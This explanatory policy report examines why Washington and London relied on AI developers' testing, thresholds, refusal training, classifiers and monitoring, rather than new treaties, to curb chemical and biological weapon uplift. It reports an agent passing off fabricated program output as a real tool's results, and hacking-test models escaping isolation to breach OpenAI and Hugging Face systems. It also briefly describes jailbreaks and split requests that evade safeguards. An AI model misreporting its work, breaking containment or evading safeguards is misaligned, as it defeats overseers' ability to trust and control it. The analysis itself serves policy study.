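# Why the United States and Britain relied on AI developers' safeguards against biological and chemical weapons

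## Two ways to keep AI from helping to make weapons

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to cause disease or poisoning. Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic chemicals. Treaties ban both. Since 2023 governments have also had to consider whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could help someone make such a weapon when they would otherwise have failed.

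The United States and the United Kingdom dealt with that risk mainly through the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies test their models for dangerous abilities and train them to refuse harmful requests, and government institutes in both countries also run checks. Neither government created new treaty arrangements to address the risk. Proposed explanations for this choice include the biological treaty's lack of verification (procedures for checking whether states keep their word), officials' focus on terrorists, the speed of AI development, the small number of leading developers, and domestic politics.

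### What the treaties require

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since March 1975, commits its members never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological or toxin weapons, or help anyone else get them. Each member must also prevent such activity on its own territory. The treaty has no inspectors, but a state that suspects another of cheating can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The treaty has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

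The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, requires members to destroy any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, declare what they hold, and accept checks on listed chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty. Its *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that any member that doubts another's compliance can request a surprise inspection, which the other has no right to refuse.

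Both conventions grew out of concern about states. In April 2004 the UN Security Council addressed non-state actors in Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member whether or not it has joined the conventions. The resolution bars states from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to pass and enforce laws against such attempts and to control the relevant materials. It defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which covers a lone attacker as well as an organised group.

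The Council could act faster than treaty negotiators usually do, but the resolution does not authorise force. Chatham House, a London think tank, wrote in its briefing *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) that the resolution's effect would depend largely on a monitoring committee and on the states willing to support it. Two decades later, Giordano (2025) argued in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, a commentary for the US National Defense University, that the resolution only partly makes up for the BWC's focus on states, because governments apply it unevenly.

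All three instruments apply to private people and firms only indirectly, by requiring governments to impose duties on those under their jurisdiction.

### What developer safeguards do instead

Developer safeguards are the measures an AI company applies to its own model to prevent misuse. The company tests the model before release and trains it to decline harmful requests. It may add a classifier, a separate program that blocks requests and answers it rates as dangerous. The company can also monitor use or limit who gets access.

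Developers put these measures into practice in 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes how several developers released models that year with extra protections because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The AI company Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not show that the model was below the company's own danger level, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached it.

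Two government bodies provide outside checks: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. But Bengio and colleagues note that in early 2026 most risk management by developers was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make parts of it a legal requirement.

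| | BWC | CWC | Resolution 1540 | Developer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Member states | Member states | All UN members | The company that runs the model |
| What it controls | Biological and toxin weapons, and help in acquiring them | Chemical weapons, listed toxic chemicals and their precursors | Non-state actors' access to weapons and related materials | What a model will answer, and for whom |
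| Who checks | Other member states | OPCW inspectors | A Security Council committee, from states' reports | The company, and for some models AISI or CAISI |
| What follows a breach | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | Collective measures, which can include sanctions | For a person, prosecution under national law; for a state, pressure from the Council | For a user, a refusal or a closed account; for a company, a legal penalty only where some law provides one |

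The bottom row shows how different the two routes are. A state that breaks a treaty has broken international law, even if nobody manages to punish it, while a company that departs from a voluntary policy has only broken a promise. But a classifier can stop a dangerous answer in the second before a user would read it, and nothing in the treaties works that fast or at that level of detail.

### Uplift

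The usual measure of the danger is uplift: how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the same person using other available tools. As a formula,

$$U = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it}).$$

The second term is there because much alarming information is already in libraries and on the internet, and a chatbot provides no uplift when it repeats a textbook to someone who already has it.

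Experimenters therefore give one group a model and another group only, say, internet access, and compare how well they do. National law and the treaties prevent them from having either group work on an actual weapon, so many use harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

How much AI models help novices has so far depended heavily on the kind of task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. Access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete it, although they made modest gains on intermediate steps. In another 2026 study, on tasks done entirely at a computer, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues also report the argument, from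 a later analysis, that laboratory trials understate the risk because hands-on know-how is less of a barrier than biologists tend to assume.

A ratio such as 4.16 is easy to misread, because it is not the *U* of the formula. If the internet-only group had got 5 percent of answers right, the group with the model would have got about 21 percent, an uplift of 16 percentage points. Had the first group got 20 percent, the same ratio would mean an uplift of 63 points. (These baselines are only illustrations.)

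Success at one stage also does not mean success in the whole project. Suppose a project needs planning and lab work, and a model raises someone's chance of getting the planning right from 20 to 80 percent while their chance of getting the lab work right stays at 1 percent. If the two are independent, the chance of finishing rises from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. That is both a fourfold increase and a rise of 0.6 percentage points, and people who disagree about AI and biological weapons are sometimes just describing the same change in these two ways. Which figure should concern a government depends on how many people might try and how much harm a single success would do.

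Both terms also depend on who is trying to make the weapon. A state laboratory with trained staff already has a high chance of success, so a model can't raise it as much. Chan and colleagues caution that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for such a laboratory, because it has the people and equipment to use it.

Refusals and classifiers act only on the first term of the formula. At best, they reduce *U* to zero, leaving the attacker with no more help than an internet search would give. Controls on materials, such as those the CWC and Resolution 1540 require, can lower both terms, because an attacker needs the materials with or without a chatbot.

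### Chatbots and biological design tools

"AI" in this debate covers two kinds of system, and developer safeguards suit one of them much better than the other.

A general-purpose chatbot answers questions in ordinary language, so the concern is that it could tutor a novice, explaining procedures and working out why an experiment went wrong. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the leading model scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering questions within their own specialities scored 22.1 percent. The test measured written answers, not work at a bench.

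A biological design tool is a model, trained on data such as protein or genetic sequences, that produces predictions or new designs. It has obvious uses in medicine. Its designs often fail, so the user needs a laboratory and enough expertise to identify the ones that work. The concern with these tools is mostly about people who already have both.

Refusal training works on a chatbot because a request in words usually reveals something about what the user wants. A design tool receives a string of letters standing for a molecule and has no representation of the user's purpose, so, as Chan and colleagues explain, there is little for it to refuse. Safeguards have to come from outside the model, for instance from limits on who can use it. In one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

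The distinction is getting harder to maintain because general-purpose models can now operate specialised tools for users, including people who could not have run them alone. Anthropic's Claude has designed new protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) by itself, and laboratory tests confirmed that they worked. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people faster or gives unskilled people abilities they lacked. A policy that relies on chatbots refusing requests addresses the risk from unskilled people better than the risk from skilled ones.

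### Why the choice is puzzling

Britain and the United States belong to both conventions and, with Russia, are the depositaries of the BWC, the governments with which other states file their documents when they join. A 2023 White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to making biological and chemical weapons. Most of the work that followed in both countries was done through AI developers, although the two governments, as depositaries, might have been expected to take a new biological danger to the treaty's members.

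Diplomacy over the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) continued through the same years, so relying on developers' safeguards did not mean giving up on treaties. In August 2026 a working group on strengthening the convention held the second-to-last session of a four-year process. Its agenda has seven topics, including verification and new developments in science. The group had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a review conference in 2027, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing science and technology but still disagreed about controls on transfers of materials and expertise.

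In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering an AI verification system. The announcement, which Fluegel (2025) called unexpected in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, came after more than two decades of US opposition to verification mechanisms for the treaty. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary on the specialist disarmament blog The Trench, found little substance in the proposal.

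Trump's proposal would use AI to police a treaty, but a state could accept every part of it without limiting what a chatbot may answer. That leaves the fairly narrow question of why both governments, while continuing their treaty diplomacy, relied on AI developers' safeguards to address the particular risk of a model helping someone make a weapon.

The two routes could also have been combined. The BWC obliges members to prevent prohibited activity within their jurisdiction. Resolution 1540 calls on states to work with industry on industry's legal duties, and its definition of "related materials" includes technology that a state has put on its national control list. A government could have made a respectable legal argument that binding rules for AI developers were a way of carrying out these obligations. Governments could therefore have relied on companies and still made the measures binding,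 so their reasons for relying on companies do not necessarily explain why the measures were voluntary.

### What would count as evidence of a motive

Governments rarely publish the options they turned down, so any account of why they acted must rest partly on indirect evidence. Officials' statements from the time are the best place to start, but they need careful reading. A minister who names terrorists as the danger has explained the purpose of a policy, but not why companies should carry it out rather than an international body. Officials may also leave out reasons that would embarrass them, such as industry pressure.

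In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026), an analyst writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as out of touch with reality. Lewis may well be right about the prospects for such an agreement. But the article appeared in August 2026, about three years after the policy took shape, and it cannot establish that anyone in Washington or London in 2023 considered an agreement and rejected it as unrealistic.

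Dates can rule out some explanations: Trump's speech of September 2025 cannot explain decisions made in 2023. If officials first cite a reason after a policy is in place, they may be using it to justify the policy afterwards, or they may have believed it all along and had no occasion to say so.

Another way to test an explanation is to apply it to cases its proponents did not have in mind. If the lack of inspectors put governments off the BWC, they should have behaved differently over chemical weapons, where inspectors exist. If relying on companies was attractive because there were few leading developers, it should become less attractive as more firms, in more countries, learn to build equally capable models. A reason that holds up in such cases deserves more confidence than one that fits only the original decision. Even so, it may have been one of several reasons, and the public record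 will often show that a motive was present but not that it was decisive.

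## How companies and government institutes test and restrict a model

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as possibly able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The accompanying safety document, *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), describes how the company reached that decision. OpenAI and other leading developers follow much the same process. They define a level of danger in advance, test the model, judge whether it has reached that level, and add protections before release. Government testers may also examine the model, but they only advise developers.

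### The thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set by a company in advance, that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry, "High" and "Critical". Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, the safeguards must already work during development.

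The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also has two thresholds, one for known kinds of weapon and one for new kinds. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company runs "early warning" tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches that threshold.

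| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Meaningful help that enables novices with basic training to create known threats | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Higher threshold | Standing in for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a threat with no human involved | None specific to these weapons |
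| Point of comparison | For the higher threshold, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | Reference scenarios that the company chooses |
| Response at the lower threshold | Classifiers, vetted access, attack testing, security against theft of the model | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | No general release until a company body accepts a written safety case |

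Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of completing some task with the tools of 2021, 3 percent with last year's best model and 3.5 percent with a new one. The new model adds 2.5 percentage points compared with 2021, but only half a point compared with last year's model. A company that always used the previous model as its baseline could report a negligible increase at every release while the total kept climbing. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by using a fixed year as the baseline. But a fixed baseline gives little idea of what withholding one model would achieve once a rival sells another that is just as capable.

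None of the definitions gives a number for how much help a model must provide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, objected that a High model might enable 0.01 percent or 100 percent of novices to create a threat. Anthropic's "significantly" and Google DeepMind's "severe" leave similar room for judgement.

Anthropic is more specific about its higher threshold. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, trying to develop a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if it can do the work for which such a team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks changes to companies'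 terms, notes that the earlier text was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. The change may have narrowed the threshold, because a model that sped up a team's work without replacing any specialist could plausibly have met the old description but would not obviously meet the new one.

The companies have also qualified what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy tied each threshold to "Required Safeguards" meant to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. At the higher threshold, it recommends that developers have security strong enough to make theft or misuse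 unlikely even by well-resourced attackers, but it promises only protections at least as strong as its present ones over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers about the most worrying threats. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision.

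### Testing what the model can do

OpenAI ran much of its biological testing on a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent, which it had trained not to refuse requests. Testers could not have learned what the model knew if it had refused to answer. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because further training or better prompting might bring out some that its testers missed.

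Knowledge tests come first because they are cheap and quick to repeat. OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote one set of questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. ChatGPT agent and the earlier model o3, both with web browsing, scored above 20 percent at every stage. A second test had 108 questions on how to fix errors introduced into common published laboratory procedures. No model reached 42 percent, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. A third test covered know-how that people usually pick up only by working in the field. Every model scored above 63 percent, the 80th percentile among PhD experts, but none matched the experts' consensus score of 80 percent.

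If a model can browse the web during a test, a high score may overstate its reasoning, because it gets the same mark for finding an answer online as for working it out. But it makes little difference to a would-be attacker where the answer came from.

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere published in April 2025. Virologists wrote 322 questions, many with images, about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, and tried to make them hard to answer with a web search. Each question lists several statements, and a respondent gets credit only by judging all of them correctly. The virologists, who could use the internet, scored 22.1 percent on average, while o3 scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of them.

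A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. The Virology Capabilities Test was not saturated in that sense in 2025. When SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent 15 of the questions that o3 usually got wrong, it failed those as well. But for showing that a model is *less* capable than an expert, which is what a company needs if it wants to rule out danger, the test was used up almost on arrival. OpenAI's own set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio had the same problem. Every model scored above the human average of 40 percent, including GPT-4o, which dated from May 2024. (That average is higher than 22.1 percent probably because OpenAI's version had an easier answer format.)

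OpenAI still uses tests of this kind to track progress. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October with a model for life-science research, lists tests of virology troubleshooting and laboratory procedures. In newer tests it lists, the model has to predict how proteins and parts of viruses behave, which is closer to the work of a biological design tool. Anthropic no longer names in advance the tests that would decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It says AI is developing too fast for that, and instead relies on a written argument about the risk, which leaves more to the reader's judgement.

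In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and they can find things that a fixed list of questions cannot. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI hired specialists from Signature Science, a firm that does national security work in the life sciences, to see whether the model could help design new biological threats. They found that it summarised the published literature well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing anything new, feasible and dangerous. SecureBio's testers were more worried. On ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The testers thought this skill at combining sources would be particularly useful to a malicious user. They also saw that when the model failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and passed off their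 output as the tool's real results.

OpenAI then had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated it about equal to a specialist on questions of knowledge and troubleshooting, and thought it could considerably help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. A beginner would still need laboratory skill and judgement, since some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back months and thousands of dollars. These were informed opinions about uplift, and the evaluations OpenAI listed for this model did not include a controlled trial with novices.

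A trial can directly measure how much a model helps people plan an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran before releasing a model. The participants had taken some college science but had not finished a degree in the relevant field. They planned attacks in invented scenarios, working only on paper. One group had the model from the start, another had only ordinary internet search, and a third planned with internet search on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which tools each participant had used.

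Gupta and colleagues use this design to estimate two quantities:

$$U_{\text{generative}} = \bar{S}_{\text{model from the start}} - \bar{S}_{\text{internet only, day 1}}$$

$$U_{\text{revisionist}} = \bar{S}_{\text{same people, day 2 with model}} - \bar{S}_{\text{same people, day 1 without}}$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is a group's average score. The first difference measures how much the model helps people make a plan from nothing, and the second measures how much it helps them improve an existing plan. The second is weaker evidence because nobody revised a plan on day 2 without the model, so some of any improvement could come from the extra day of work.

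In the Amazon trial, plans made with the model were sometimes rated equivalent to an expert's instructions. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material increase in ability only for radiological weapons, not for biological or chemical ones. This is a good reason not to treat a striking answer as proof that a model makes its users more capable. Comparing companies is even harder. According to Gupta and colleagues, a review of developers' reports found none that met a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

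OpenAI tests models mainly for biological ability because it considers the worst biological threats more severe than the worst chemical ones. It uses the results to rate models in a single category that covers both, so a model that is unusually capable in dangerous chemistry could be harder to spot.

### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

After testing, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders decide. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide on safeguards with inconclusive evidence.

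Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under a stricter set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) called the step a precaution, because the company could no longer clearly rule out danger as it had for every previous model. The protections included measures against theft of the model and others aimed narrowly at its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

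In June OpenAI still placed o3 below High, according to BGR. The following month it treated ChatGPT agent as High, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, that the new one was somewhat better, and that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold without any one of them looking important.

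Anthropic and OpenAI followed a rule that favours adding extra safeguards when a company is unsure whether a model is dangerous. A company that waited for proof of danger would have released both models without them. The rule is easy to defend when wrongly leaving the safeguards out could at worst lead to an epidemic, while adding them unnecessarily would at worst involve some extra expense and frustrate some biologists. But the rule depends heavily on what a company accepts as ruling danger out, and the company itself decides that. It is also much easier to follow when the safeguards are ready than when the company would have to hold back a product.

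OpenAI faced that harder case in August 2026, over hacking rather than biology. It announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and paused work on it. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against harmful actions, though it now rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI could therefore release a model that crossed even its highest threshold, provided it judged its safeguards good enough.

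Anthropic has since assumed that its strongest models reach the lower threshold in biology and chemistry, which covers non-novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessments, records that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, had probably crossed it, because the model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached it too.

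Attention has therefore moved to the higher threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt is reasonable, because there are at most a few hundred people against whom a model would have to be measured, and nobody can run a trial in which a team develops a new weapon. The evidence that a model has not crossed the higher threshold is therefore less direct than the evidence Anthropic had about Claude Opus 4 and the lower threshold, when it declined to conclude that the model had not crossed it.

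### What each safeguard does and misses

Developers can start restricting a model before they train it, by removing dangerous material from its training text. A model that never learned the material cannot reveal it, however a user words the request. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study with contributors from AISI, tested this on fairly small models and found that the filtered ones still lacked the removed biology knowledge after a good deal of further training designed to teach it. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, and a model that browses the web can look for such information itself. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, because much of what would help an attacker is ordinary microbiology that a vaccine researcher needs.

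Refusal training comes later, and it lets the model take the whole conversation into account without a separate program. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company can make GPT-6 Astra more cautious with users it has flagged as possibly high-risk, so that the model also declines some questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. However, whether a model refuses can depend on how a request is worded. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, for instance by disguising the request. A user may also split a dangerous project into questions that each look innocent. If the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, a user can train the refusals away.

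Developers use classifiers partly because a model's refusals can fail. Anthropic (2026) explains the design of its classifiers in a log of its safety policy that goes back to plans from October 2024. One classifier checks the user's request. Another scores the answer as the model writes it, updating the score with each new fragment of text, so that it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. Anthropic retrains the classifiers as its staff and outside testers find new ways around them. But a classifier has to decide in an instant, and it will miss some disguised requests or, if the company makes it stricter, block more innocent ones.

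*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) gives some evidence that safeguards restrict harmless requests. Richter put 73 harmless science questions to several chatbots. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly blocked three of them, on storing protein samples and on how bacteria grow. The text of more than half of ChatGPT's answers contained no figures, which Richter counted as excessive moderation. That measure is crude, since the questions did not ask for figures and an answer may lack them simply because it is short. The three blocked questions are better evidence, but one researcher's informal test cannot establish a general rate.

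Account monitoring is slower but allows a more thorough review. Anthropic planned to have a small, cheap model review conversations afterward and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, with human reviewers for the difficult cases. Monitoring can detect a pattern across many requests, and the company can then close the account or fix the weakness. But by then the user has already read the answers, and if someone opens several accounts or moves between companies, each monitor has only some of their requests.

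Vetted access is for people whose legitimate work the other safeguards obstruct. A scientist studying a dangerous virus for good reasons will ask many of the questions that classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic exempts trusted users from some classifiers after checking their trustworthiness and whether their purpose is beneficial, and OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-6. This allows a company to be strict with the public while still supporting medical research. It also makes the company responsible for deciding who may do sensitive science, and it offers little protection against a vetted insider who misuses the model or someone who has a vetted user's password.

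All of these safeguards except data filtering and refusal training run on the company's own computers. A thief who copied the model would avoid the classifiers and monitoring and could train it to stop refusing, which is why Anthropic activated security measures and misuse protections together in May 2025.

The usual argument for having many layers is that an attacker must get past every one of them. If each of three layers independently missed one dangerous request in ten, only one in a thousand would get through:

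$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001.$$

The layers of safeguards are unlikely to fail independently, because a disguised request that fools the model may fool the classifier for the same reason. More attacks will therefore usually get through than one would expect from multiplying the layers' failure rates, and only attacks on the complete system can show how many more.

### What government testers add

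CAISI and AISI test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

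Developers often give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, for the same reason that OpenAI tests helpful-only versions. If a protected model gives a harmless answer, the model may be unable to give a harmful one, or its safeguards may have prevented it. A government that plans for stolen models or successful jailbreaks needs to know which. Testers need the safeguards switched on only when they are testing the safeguards themselves.

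Testing models with reduced safeguards carries its own risk. In 2026, such models escaped isolation during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Although this was a company's test of hacking rather than biology, the government institutes also handle models with reduced safeguards and need to contain them just as securely.

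CAISI can also call on people whom a company cannot easily hire. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings together specialists from across the US government, including the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security. These specialists can take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. A company's biologist can usually tell whether an answer is scientifically correct, but it takes someone with a security clearance to judge whether the answer also reveals a detail that governments have kept secret about past weapons programmes. Even the test questions may be too sensitive to show the developer.

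Little of this work is public, though AISI has published more detailed findings on biology and chemistry than CAISI has. In May 2024 AISI reported that several models had answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions in the two subjects about as well as people with PhD-level training. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus with a model's help as with the internet alone. It also found that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts by up to 90 percent at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Writing a workable plan is different from completing an experiment, so these findings do not contradict the laboratory trial in which novices with a model did no better than novices without one, but they make it hard to argue that missing knowledge is still the main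 obstacle.

AISI also looks for weaknesses in the safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI non-public versions of its biological protections, along with helpful-only models and internal policy guidance. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its systems in response to some of them. An institute normally acts on a bad result by telling the developer, which then repairs the fault, adds a restriction or decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. NIST says the agreements are meant to drive "voluntary product improvements".

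As of early December 2026, the agreements gave neither CAISI nor AISI the power to block a release. A developer could disagree with either institute and still publish the model the same day. It would risk its reputation and perhaps its relations with the government, which may matter a good deal to a company that wants public contracts. Some developers now have legal duties as well. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices line up with a California law and a European Union code, but neither the law nor the code gives CAISI or AISI a veto.

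So the company still decides whether to release a model, under rules it can rewrite. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, which dated mostly from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. In the same week, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Two months later, the company urged governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release.

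## What Washington and London asked of developers, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven American companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Over the next three years the US and UK governments mostly obtained further promises from developers. The main exception, a US executive order requiring developers to report their test results, lasted less than fifteen months.

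### Promises, then a duty to report

President Joe Biden's administration negotiated the July 2023 commitments. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outsiders test models for weaknesses, including ways a model could make biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. They had no statutory basis and carried no penalty, but the companies said they intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", which suggests that both sides expected binding rules to follow.

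On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets a president collect information from industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" to report its training plans, its protections against theft of the model and the results of its safety tests. Until NIST had written guidance on testing, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

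The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a large, broadly trained model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its first example of such a task was helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model met the definition even if its safeguards kept users from reaching the dangerous ability, so a company could not avoid reporting by training its model to refuse.

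Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so the order used computing power as a temporary stand-in. A developer had to report a general model if training took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

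$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of pieces of data, or tokens, that the model processes in training. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would just cross the general threshold. Ten billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens would be enough for the biological one.

The lower reporting threshold for biological models made sense because they are much smaller than chatbots. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about $10^{24}$ operations to train, ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one. The order set no lower threshold for chemistry, so the developer of a design tool trained on toxic molecules would have had to report it only if training used as much computing power as the largest chatbots.

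The order required developers to report to Commerce but gave the department no power to stop a release, however alarming the results. In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems. In September Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when Biden left office. The order also told the State Department to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those the American companies had made.

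In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The order had given the government only the results of the companies' own tests. The agreements were voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. A national security memorandum that October required the institute to examine, among other things, whether models could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons.

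### Repeal

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In a second order three days later, he said his administration was removing policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". The revocation ended developers' duty to report, but the voluntary testing agreements survived because they had never depended on the order for their force.

Concern about biology also continued. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he complained that others had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Yet under the same announcement, CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick evidently objected to regulation and the wider safety agenda, but he kept the work on weapons.

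The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate their frontier models for national security risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* compares this provision to one in Biden's memorandum. The plan's other main remedy was stricter screening of people who order synthetic DNA. The plan imposed no duties on AI companies because it was a list of recommended actions for federal agencies.

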